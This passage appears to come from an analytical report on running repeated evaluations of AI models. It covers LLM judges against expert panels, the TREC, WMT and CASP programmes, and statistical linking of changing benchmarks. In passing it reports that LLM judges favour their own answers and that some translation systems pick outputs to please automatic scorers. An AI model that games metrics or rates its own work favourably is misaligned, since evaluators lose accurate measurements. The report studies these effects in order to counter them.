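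The rescaled scores can still be used to compare the systems' rankings across languages. Kimi K3 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol took the top two places in all four languages, with no significant difference between them overall. The order of the other three varied. Xiaomi's system, for example, came last in English but third in Japanese. The top pair's lead is convincing because four separate panels found it. The changes among the other three could reflect the languages, the web pages each system found, or the tastes of a panel with as few as two members.

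With little extra work, Hu and colleagues could have estimated how generous each panel was if some bilingual clinicians had marked answers in two languages, or if every panel had also marked the same 20 answers in English. A statistician can help with this only before the marking starts, because later analysis can't replace the missing marks.

The study also shows the limits of a panel drawn from one profession. It sorted the questions into four levels of complexity, but average scores were almost the same at every level, from 16.7 to 17.2. No patients or trainees helped write the questions, and the rubric did not cover readability, so the top-scoring explanation may be one that a student can't follow.

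### Can a model do the marking instead?

One objection to using a panel is the time it takes. Twenty clinicians spent a week producing 960 ratings, while a model judge can produce thousands in far less time, without fatigue and with the same instructions for each answer. If its ratings also agree with experts' ratings as well as the experts' ratings agree with each other, a panel seems to add little.

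Recent measurements support this objection. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several model judges scored 72 research ideas. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts and GPT-5.5 chose the better of two research reports written by AI.

| Study | Measure | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InsightPro* (GPT-6 Astra) | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* (GPT-5.5) | Same choice | 68% | 58% |
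| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (validity) | Kappa | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

*DeepSurvey* (2026) replaced one member of a human panel with a model. The panel's agreement, measured by a version of kappa for groups, fell only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64.

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Suppose that on every pair of reports, 70% of experts prefer the same one. Two experts picked at random then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a judge that always chooses the more popular report agrees with a random expert 70% of the time. GPT-5.5's 68% is close to that 70%, but the study used only 10 pairs, and its margin of error runs from 54% to 80%.

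In these studies, a strong model judge is about as good as one more expert. Matching an expert is less impressive where the experts themselves disagree. In *InsightPro*, the experts agreed least about whether an idea was sound, and on this criterion even GPT-6 Astra agreed with them less than they agreed with one another. Cheaper judges also did worse, with a correlation of only 0.43 for the small open model Qwen3.8-27B.

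Results vary much more across a whole field. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Thirteen gave a simple rate of agreement with experts, which ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Ten reported kappa, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. One of these ten found 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59, a result similar to that of the two lawyers. In another study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so a high figure is hard to interpret without knowing which experts the judge had to match.

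A model judge can also agree well with experts on average but mark a particular criterion unreliably. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a test of how models respond to users with signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three model judges matched the clinicians' consensus with a kappa of 0.74. Kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34, for whether the answer embellished the user's beliefs, to 0.97, for whether it failed to refer the user to help. In law, *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. It called a kappa of 0.452 "substantial" agreement, but by the usual labels that is moderate.

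### Bias and the limits of consistency

Consistency reduces random error but not bias. If a judge overrates long answers, marking ten times as many answers will make the estimated score more precise, but it will still be biased. Human markers have biases too, but different people's biases partly cancel out.

The best-documented bias is a preference for the judge's own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

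Everyone ranked the same answers, so better writing can't explain this preference. It remained when the judges had no rubric, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even with rubrics made up of separate criteria. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour other models from the same company.

Hiding names doesn't solve the problem. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, revealing them weakened the preference slightly, by about 0.09 places. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), where models judged selections instead of written answers, the preference disappeared when there were no labels. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score whether or not the label was true, and labelling it as another's lowered the score.

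The two results are compatible if much of the preference in written answers comes from style and shared opinions about what a good answer contains. If a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe, that error will appear in its answer, and the model will then approve the answer as a judge. Removing the label can't prevent this, but it is still sensible because labels can add their own bias.

Using several judges from different companies helps more. If all eight models judge every answer and the assessors average the ranks, a model's vote for itself improves its position by only about 0.15 places (1.22 divided by 8). This is fair only if every model under test is also a judge, since a ninth model without a vote would be at a small disadvantage. Li and colleagues also recommend shuffling the answers and controlling their length, because judges may favour the first answer or the longest.

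A standing assessment may also lose its judge model if the developer withdraws that snapshot. The next round then needs a new judge, which may be stricter. Assessors can handle this as they would a change in human markers, by keeping a set of old answers that experts have marked and running every new judge on it. They should replace some of these answers from time to time and include unusual ones. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human markers with a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts.

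This suggests dividing the work by criterion. In the first round, experts and model judges mark the same few hundred answers, and the assessors measure agreement on each criterion. The models can then take over the criteria on which the experts agree well with one another and the models match the experts about as well. Experts mark the remaining criteria, plus a random sample of everything the models mark. In the psychosis test, the models would mark referrals and clinicians would check the answers for embellishment.

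## How did earlier fields run evaluations year after year?

Researchers in document search, machine translation and structural biology were running repeated evaluations long before chat assistants existed. One programme in each field has lasted for decades.

| | TREC | WMT (general task) | CASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find relevant documents | Translate unseen texts | Predict the shapes of molecules |
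| First round | 1992 | 2006 | 1994 |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Every two years |
| Who sets the tasks | Volunteer coordinators and NIST staff | Organisers from universities and companies | Organisers, using structures that laboratories offer |
| Who marks | Assessors at NIST | Professional annotators (in 2025) | Independent assessors, who compare entries with experiments |

### TREC and pooling

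In the 1960s, the librarian Cyril Cleverdon compared indexing methods on a collection of 1,400 documents and 225 requests. By 1990 researchers were losing faith in such tests, as Voorhees (2007) explains in *TREC*. The collections were too small to convince companies that ran search systems, and research groups rarely used the same data and measures. In 1991 DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked NIST to build a large collection, and NIST proposed a regular workshop to go with it. About 100 people from 25 groups attended the first Text REtrieval Conference in November 1992, according to Harman's *Overview of TREC-1*.

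Each round has several "tracks", or tasks, which volunteers propose and coordinate. In a typical track, the organisers release a set of documents and about 50 topics, each describing what someone wants to find. Participants run their own systems and send NIST a ranked list of documents for each topic. NIST's assessors then judge which documents are relevant. The round ends with a conference where participants argue about methods and plan the next round.

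Nobody can read a million documents for each of 50 topics, so TREC uses pooling. For each topic, NIST usually takes the 100 documents that each system ranked highest, removes duplicates and has an assessor judge the rest. Documents outside this pool count as irrelevant. With 25 systems, the assessor reads at most 2,500 documents per topic. If only 100 of the million documents were relevant, a random sample of that size would usually contain none of them.

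NIST publishes the judgments so that researchers can test later systems without paying for new marking. But a later system may find relevant documents that no assessor read, and these count as irrelevant. Suppose seven of its top ten documents are relevant, but three of those seven are missing from the pool. Its measured precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, is 40% instead of 70%. An older system with five relevant documents in its top ten, all in the pool, would score higher, at 50%. Systems that work differently from their predecessors are the most likely to be underrated.

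Voorhees argues that the pools for the standard collections contain enough relevant documents for fair comparisons, but studies of collections with millions of web pages suggest that pooling fails once a collection is large enough. If 10,000 pages are relevant to a topic, 25 systems contributing 100 pages each can put at most a quarter of them in the pool. Organisers can check for the problem by removing the documents that only one system found and rescoring that system as if it had not contributed to the pool. If its rank drops sharply, new systems need fresh judgments.

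The same thing can happen with language models. Suppose the law faculty asks several assistants to find every judgment on a point of tenancy law, and its lawyers check only the cases this year's models cite. Next year a better model may lose marks for citing a sound case that isn't on the list of checked cases. The faculty should have a lawyer check the new cases in every round, then rescore the older models against the longer list.

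NIST and the US Department of Defense co-sponsor TREC, according to NIST's *About TREC*. Participants get documents, judgments and scoring software that few could afford to produce alone. Almost 300 groups had taken part by 2007. New tracks also keep TREC from depending on one task. NIST's list of tracks includes spam, legal search, podcasts and health misinformation.

Voorhees, who managed the NIST group responsible for search, credits TREC with much of the field's progress. Search systems became about twice as effective over the first eight rounds, judging by one team's reruns of its old systems. It is harder to know how much of that improvement TREC caused, since there was no comparable field without it.

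### WMT and the change of markers

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, began as a workshop. Its general task tests whole translation systems. The 2025 round covered 30 language pairs, and people marked the translations for half of them (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

The organisers collect new texts every year to avoid using ones that are already in training data. For 2025 they took news articles from February, social media posts from March and April, and an amateur story that appeared online in April. They used only texts originally written in the source language, because translated texts have an unnatural style that can distort the results. The Japanese stories date from 1938 and 1942 and were new only to the web, having recently joined a digital archive. Earlier exposure to a story in Japanese is a smaller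 problem than a leaked exam question, since the model still has to translate the story, but an existing translation could reveal the answer.

Ordinary texts had also become too easy for strong systems. The organisers therefore used a program that estimates how hard a text will be to translate, using only the original. They kept the hardest news, speech and social media texts, and discarded any that were garbled.

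WMT has had to change how it scores translations too. In earlier rounds, raters, many of them crowd workers, gave each translation a single score from 0 to 100. These scores became too coarse as systems improved. Two translations of a contract can both read smoothly and earn 90, even if one has turned "may" into "must". For most language pairs in 2025, professional annotators used Error Span Annotation, where they highlight each error, mark its severity, and then give an overall score. For two pairs, they used a more detailed scheme that also classifies the errors.

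Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair when programs scored the translations, but human markers placed it well below the best systems. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that some systems produce many candidate translations and submit the one an automatic scorer prefers, which gives them an advantage when a similar program does the marking.

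Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was the best system overall and led in 14 language pairs. The human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 pairs. Their quality depended on the skill of particular translators and the time they had, so this result doesn't prove that machines now translate better than the best professionals.

For its next round, held in Budapest in November, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously broken ones, and not to release a preliminary automatic ranking. It also added instructions to the texts, such as a glossary to follow or a request for formal language, since language models can now handle such instructions. Annotators would judge several translations of a text at once, using a contrastive form of Error Span Annotation described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). Comparing translations side by side makes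 small differences easier to notice, but a decent translation may look worse beside an excellent one, so its score can depend on its competitors.

WMT also planned to do without human translations for many language pairs, and to encourage translators to edit machine output for the others. This saves work, but an edited machine translation is not an independent example of what a person would write.

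### CASP before and after AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Finding that shape by experiment can take a long time, so researchers try to predict it from the sequence. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, tests these predictions on structures that laboratories have nearly solved but not published.

CASP's organisers planned to release sequences from late April to the end of July 2026 and close the modelling season on August 31 (CASP, 2026). Laboratories must keep their results confidential until then. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. They can't compete in the part they judge, and participants may not contact them directly. Assessors can introduce new measures, but where possible they also apply those from the previous round.

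One of the main measures for single proteins is GDT_TS:

$$\text{GDT\_TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

$P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted position is within $d$ ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the measured one, after the assessor has lined up the two structures. If 60% of the positions are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is about 84.

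In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 raised the median of the best scores above 90. CASP's organisers (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) write in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that AlphaFold2 "largely solved" the prediction of single-protein structures. The evidence was unusually strong because AlphaFold2 could not have memorised unpublished structures, its competitors had worked on the same proteins, and its predictions were often as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows.

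Scores for single proteins barely changed between 2022 and 2024. Unlike the makers of most AI benchmarks, the organisers knew roughly how high scores could go, so they could attribute the plateau to the limits of the measurements. Some predictions were good enough to help laboratories correct small errors in their own structures.

CASP kept testing predictions for single proteins to find the remaining weaknesses, and most of the lower scores were for very large proteins. It also added harder problems. In 2022 it introduced pilot categories for RNA, molecules that change shape, and the small molecules that bind to proteins, which matter for drug design. In 2024 it stopped telling participants at the outset how many copies of each protein a complex contained, because researchers often don't know this either. Results were much worse in some of these areas. For RNA, AI methods did no better than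 traditional ones, and nearly all predictions were poor when there was no similar structure to copy from.

In their call for 2026 targets, CASP's organisers asked laboratories for structures that AlphaFold3 predicts poorly. This leaves more room for progress, but the results can't show how well AlphaFold3 works on an ordinary protein. A new method may look better than AlphaFold3 partly because the organisers looked for cases where AlphaFold3 fails.

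The conference began in Rome on November 30. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won several categories, including complexes of immune molecules. Their information came from the center itself. A first place shows only that a method beat its competitors, and in a category where most predictions are poor, the winner may still be too inaccurate to use.

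CASP depends on a lot of donated work. In 2024, 56 laboratory groups supplied the structures, and 110 research groups submitted over 128,000 predictions. Laboratories can co-author papers in a special journal issue, and the groups with the best or most interesting methods may speak at the conference. The US National Institutes of Health also paid CASP's centre $638,990 in fiscal 2024, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

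### What carries over to language models

CASP's approach to leaks is the most useful to copy. An assessor of language models could ask about unpublished laboratory results, collect the answers and mark them once the results are published. The assessor would need a steady supply of such results, and would probably have to offer the laboratories something in return, as CASP does.

CASP's rule separating markers from competitors is also worth copying. WMT is less strict, and its 2025 organisers included employees of Google, whose model came out best. There is no sign that they favoured it, and WMT publishes the translations and human judgments so that others can check them. But a programme whose results affect a company's sales would be safer with CASP's rule.

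All three programmes changed their tasks as systems improved, and WMT changed its marking as well. This suggests that a standing assessment should set aside time and money in each round for redesigning the next one.

These lessons come from programmes that survived, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mention D3R, a programme that spent some years assessing predictions of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. It is no longer active, though it may have followed much of the same advice.

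### Where the comparison fails

TREC has several tracks and CASP several categories, but each programme is built roughly around one kind of task, and the specialists in its field broadly agree on what a good result looks like. A general-purpose model may both give tenancy advice and write code, so its assessors need a different panel for each use, and can't combine the results into one score without deciding how much each use matters.

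General-purpose models have also begun to attempt the specialists' tasks. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on predicting protein structures. They did reasonably well with access to databases of known sequences and structures but much worse without it, so the score depends on the tools as well as the model, as with other agents. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

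The earlier programmes also relied on willing participants, who ran their own systems and explained their methods. CASP gives no recognition to groups that don't submit a description, and WMT requires a paper. AI companies have less reason to take part in a test they might do badly on. WMT has partly solved this by collecting translations itself, which it did for 24 of the 60 systems in 2025. Organisers can then test a model without the developer's cooperation, but they may not learn how it works or what it was trained on. Letting companies run their own models would be riskier, because they could pick the best of many answers or have staff correct them.

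Language models also change too quickly for these schedules. They went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to solving most of it in eight months, while CASP's rounds are two years apart. Even WMT's yearly schedule is slow for language models. In 2026, translations were due on July 2 and the conference was in November, by which time developers had released newer models. WMT also doesn't check whether the systems it has tested stay the same. If an online translation service gets worse in August, the November results won't reflect the decline.

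## How can scores be compared when the test keeps changing?

CASP measures every prediction in ångströms, but a higher score in one round doesn't prove that methods have improved, because that year's proteins may have been easier. Anyone who updates a test of language models has the same problem. The law faculty's old questions leak and become less useful, but if the faculty writes new ones, a rise from 75% to 81% could mean that the assistants have improved or that the new questions are easier.

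### Ways to renew a test

LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark from 2024, collects dated problems from contest websites, so testers can limit a model's score to problems newer than its training data. In the benchmark's tests, some DeepSeek models did much worse on one site's problems published after September 2023 than on that site's earlier ones, which suggests that the models had trained on the earlier ones.

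The newest models can be tested on the fewest problems. If the contests supply 40 suitable problems a month, a model whose training ended three months ago can be tested on only 120, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Models with different training cutoffs also get different problems, unless the tester limits them all to problems from the most recent period. Artificial Analysis now lists LiveCodeBench as a legacy evaluation.

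LiveBench, from the same year, covers a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, reasoning and data analysis. Its makers base questions on recent competitions, research papers and news articles. They planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month and to keep the newest ones private for a while. No model reached 70% at launch, while the five best models in Akhtar and colleagues' study scored around 79%. The difference doesn't measure how much models improved, because the questions changed too.

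On Dynabench, which Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, people tried to write questions that a particular model would get wrong. They saw the model's answer at once. If the model was wrong and other people confirmed the right answer, the question went into the collection. The researchers then trained a stronger model and began another round.

Dynabench now matters mainly as history, but anyone who selects questions because a particular model fails them will have trouble comparing models. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes. If the writers keep only the questions that the first model failed, it will score 0% and the second model will still score 80%.

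Choosing hard questions by testing several models is fairer than using only one, but it still changes what a score means. CritPt v2 is a private set of 70 research-level physics questions, and Artificial Analysis uses a hard subset of it for its own index. It left out the 30 questions that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solved the 30 omitted questions, it would score 84% on the full set.

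**Rotating private questions.** An assessor can write a large set of private questions, use some in each round, and publish the retired ones so that outsiders can inspect them. Artificial Analysis does something similar with AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The October 2026 version dropped saturated and already public questions, added new ones, and came with a new public sample that gives about the same results as the private set.

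Artificial Analysis also reported that models scored 2 points lower on average after the change. The median drop was only 0.6, so some models must have lost much more than others. Adding 2 points to every score on the new version would therefore not make the new scores comparable with the old ones.

### An index that changed three times in eight weeks

The history of the weighted Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows what can go wrong when nobody links the versions of a test. Artificial Analysis (2026) held back changes for months to keep the index stable while companies released major models. On September 4, 2026, it released version 4.2, which dropped GPQA-Diamond because it had become saturated and added two harder tests of office work and document reading. Version 4.3 followed three days later, replacing a banking test and upgrading a programming one, according to Artificial Analysis'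 *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. On October 27, version 5 removed three benchmarks, added two and upgraded three more.

The best open-weight model (one whose weights the developer releases, or in this case had promised to release) was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. The two versions can't be read as one series showing that open models fell back between September and October, because nearly 7 of the 12 points come from two tests, one new and one upgraded, which together carry a quarter of the weight. The larger gap may well be the more accurate one, since harder tests leave more room for strong models to pull ahead.

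GPT-6.1 Sol gained 10 points in version 4.3 when it went from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort, and 20 points in version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gain grew from 20 points to 29. A point therefore represents a different amount of improvement in each version, and adding a fixed number to the old scores would not make them comparable with the new ones.

When it released version 5, Artificial Analysis also launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. Separating the two makes sense because people choosing a model today need current tests more than a long series of comparable scores.

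### How anchor items link two rounds

To put two rounds on one scale, assessors need something that stays the same in both. In educational testing this is often a set of anchor items, questions kept from one round to the next. Testers combine them with item response theory, a statistical method that separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a right answer is

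$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, $a$, controls how sharply that chance rises with ability. If a model's ability is 0.7 above a question's difficulty, it succeeds about 67% of the time when $a$ is 1 and 80% of the time when $a$ is 2. A question with a wrong answer in its key tends to have a very low $a$, because better models are hardly more likely to match the key.

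A program finds the values of $\theta$, $a$ and $b$ that best fit the record of which models answered which questions correctly. The fit depends on $\theta$ and $b$ only through their difference, so adding 3 to every ability ($\theta$) and every difficulty ($b$) would not change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and programs often set it at the average ability of the models in that round. If next year's models are better on average, a score of zero will represent a higher ability next year than it does now.

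Suppose every question has $a=1$, and the anchor items have an average difficulty of 0.4 on the first round's scale and −0.1 on the second's. The questions are the same, so they look easier only because the zero has moved up by 0.5. The assessors correct for this by adding 0.5 to every ability from the second round. A model with a second-round ability of 1.2 then has an ability of 1.7 on the first round's scale. They can now estimate how it would do on a first-round question of difficulty 1.0 that it has never answered:

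$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(1.7-1.0))}\approx0.67$$

If $a$ varies between questions, the two scales can also have units of different sizes. One simple method multiplies the second-round abilities by the ratio of the anchors' spread in the first round to their spread in the second, then shifts them.

In practice, the anchors don't all shift by the same amount, so the link is more precise when there are more of them. If their shifts have a standard deviation of 0.6, the correction has a standard error of about 0.19 with ten anchors and 0.09 with forty. The anchors should also cover the same subjects as the rest of the test. If they were all about contracts, the faculty would mistake an improvement in contract law for an improvement in law as a whole.

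A small programme may not be able to use this method, because a faculty testing five assistants would have to estimate each question's difficulty from only five answers. The faculty would do better to use a model as the anchor by retesting an old snapshot on the new questions, as in the earlier example.

### When an anchor leaks

A leaked anchor makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose ten anchors should all look 0.5 easier in the second round, but new models have memorised the answers to two of them, and those two look 2.0 easier. The average shift is then 0.8, so the assessors add 0.3 too much to the estimated ability of every new model, including any that never saw the leaked questions.

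The error changes every model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking within the round and nobody will notice it there. Assessors should plot each anchor's difficulty in both rounds. In this example, the two leaked questions would stand out, and the median shift would still be 0.5. But if all ten anchors had leaked to a similar degree, none would stand out and the leak would look like general progress. An old snapshot can also help detect this, because its weights can't have absorbed anything after it was saved. If its ability is 0.3 in the first round and −0.2 on the second round's new questions, the true shift is about 0.5.

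Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in real data. Zhu used 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate the quality of AI models, then calculated how fast the price of a given quality was falling. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or roughly a halving each year. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly affected the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate.

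Leaks may not explain all of that change, since the flagged benchmarks could also differ from the others in age or difficulty. The result is still a serious concern for a repeated assessment, because contamination could distort measurements of progress even if it doesn't change how models rank.

### Choosing questions to suit each model

Once question difficulties are on a common scale, models can be compared even if they answer different questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses such a scale to choose questions for each model during the test, as some computerised school exams do.

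They first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks from the public results of 102 models. Every test begins with the same question. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused question with the highest Fisher information:

$$I=a^2P(1-P)$$

A question's Fisher information is largest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. With discrimination $a=1$, a question at exactly the model's level has a value of 0.25, while one two units easier has only 0.10. The program therefore moves a strong model quickly to hard questions and rarely picks questions with low discrimination.

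Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on versions of six open models saved at different stages of training. They measured how much a model's rank differed between two benchmarks that test the same ability, and how much scores fluctuated from one saved version to the next.

| Questions per benchmark | Method | Average error in rank | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random questions, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 |
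| 10 | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 500 | Random questions, plain accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| 500 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.3 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, most of the method's advantage in ranking disappears, but its scores still fluctuate only half as much. Most of the improvement in ranking comes from estimating ability instead of counting right answers, while most of the reduction in fluctuation comes from choosing the questions.

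The method also kept HellaSwag, an older test of everyday reasoning, useful for longer. Late in one model's training, its accuracy on the test had stopped rising clearly, but its estimated ability continued to improve. On MMLU, the program picked a question with a wrong answer key about once in every 100 tests of 100 questions, while random selection included one in most tests.

These benefits depend on the original 102 models. If none of them could solve some questions, the program has no basis for ranking those questions by difficulty, so it can't separate two new models that have reached that level. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the difficulty estimates regularly. This is a problem for private tests, because new questions must be sent to dozens of models to estimate their difficulty. The program also reuses the most informative questions, and a leak of those would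 do the most damage.

### Whole benchmarks as links

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) explains that the index's underlying method uses an incomplete table of scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination. The method therefore treats a whole benchmark as a single question.

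Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and all benchmarks have a discrimination of 1. A model from 2024 scores 62% on it, which corresponds to a capability of 0.5. A model from 2025 scores 82% on the same benchmark, so its capability is 1.5. It scores 18% on a new benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of 3. A model from 2026 takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is also 3. It is 2.5 units ahead of the 2024 model, although the two have no test in common.

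Errors can spread along the same chain. If leaked questions had raised the 2025 model's score on the old benchmark to 90%, its capability would appear to be 2.2. The new benchmark's difficulty and the 2026 model's capability would then both appear to be 3.7, even though the 2026 model never took the leaked test. The real index has many overlapping models and benchmarks, which should reduce the effect of such errors. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the statistical model that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

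Lin and Lin's results support keeping older benchmarks in such a calculation. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported on 148 benchmarks and used them to predict how models would rank on benchmarks they had left out. In their main comparison, the predicted rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual rankings when they used only ten selected benchmarks, and 0.84 with the full set. A benchmark that is too easy for the strongest models can still separate weaker models that all fail the harder ones.

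Several near-copies of one benchmark can dominate the result from a large set. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks and weighted everything equally, models moved by about two places in the ranking on average. Giving similar benchmarks less weight reduced this to 0.63 places. The weighting didn't improve the predictions, so its benefit is mainly protection against duplicates.

A single scale also hides differences between kinds of work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower. Careful linking can't prevent this, because the index gives each model only one number.

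### Human working time as a scale

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, avoids anchor items by measuring difficulty in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which has the form

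$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\log_2 h-\log_2 t))}$$

This is the earlier formula with the logarithm of the human time, $t$, as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon, $h$, as the ability. With $a=1$ and a horizon of 4 hours, a model would complete 88% of one-hour tasks and 12% of 16-hour tasks. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works. The human times are for someone new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish a "two-hour" task sooner.

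METR can in principle add a new task as soon as it knows how long people take to do it, but human time is an imperfect guide to what models find hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

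The choice of tasks matters too. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, revised 53 of those it kept, and moved to new testing software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives results for models that it tested on both sets:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 snapshot) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
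| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. Most of the individual changes were within the margins of error. METR found that the new software contributed little, and it thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR could measure the effect only because it had retested old models, and it retested just 14 of 33, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

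The hardest part is finding tasks that are long enough. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. In January it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Because timing people on such long tasks is expensive, only five had measured times and the rest had estimates. When Claude Opus 4.6 appeared soon afterwards, its horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. By May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

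METR's November update added much longer tasks. Models' time horizons had been about an hour in March 2025. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

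The models did less well on tasks in the update that a program can't easily mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them to be useful, and that people were better than models at scoring philosophical arguments. METR found that models are improving on such tasks as well, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks doesn't imply the same horizon on research that depends on judgement.

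The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, varying how it treats the times people took to complete tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between workers could change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same proportion. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest workers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the growth in horizons would look slower. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

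## What did universities and newsrooms find when they tested again?

Some universities and newsrooms have retested AI systems using people who already judge such work, such as lecturers who mark assignments and journalists who check stories. They didn't use anchor items or a statistical model of difficulty. Nine Australian academics and the BBC both reached a second round this way. In both cases, collecting new answers was easier than working out how much of the change in results came from the AI systems and how much from the test.

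### Engineering coursework in 2023 and 2024

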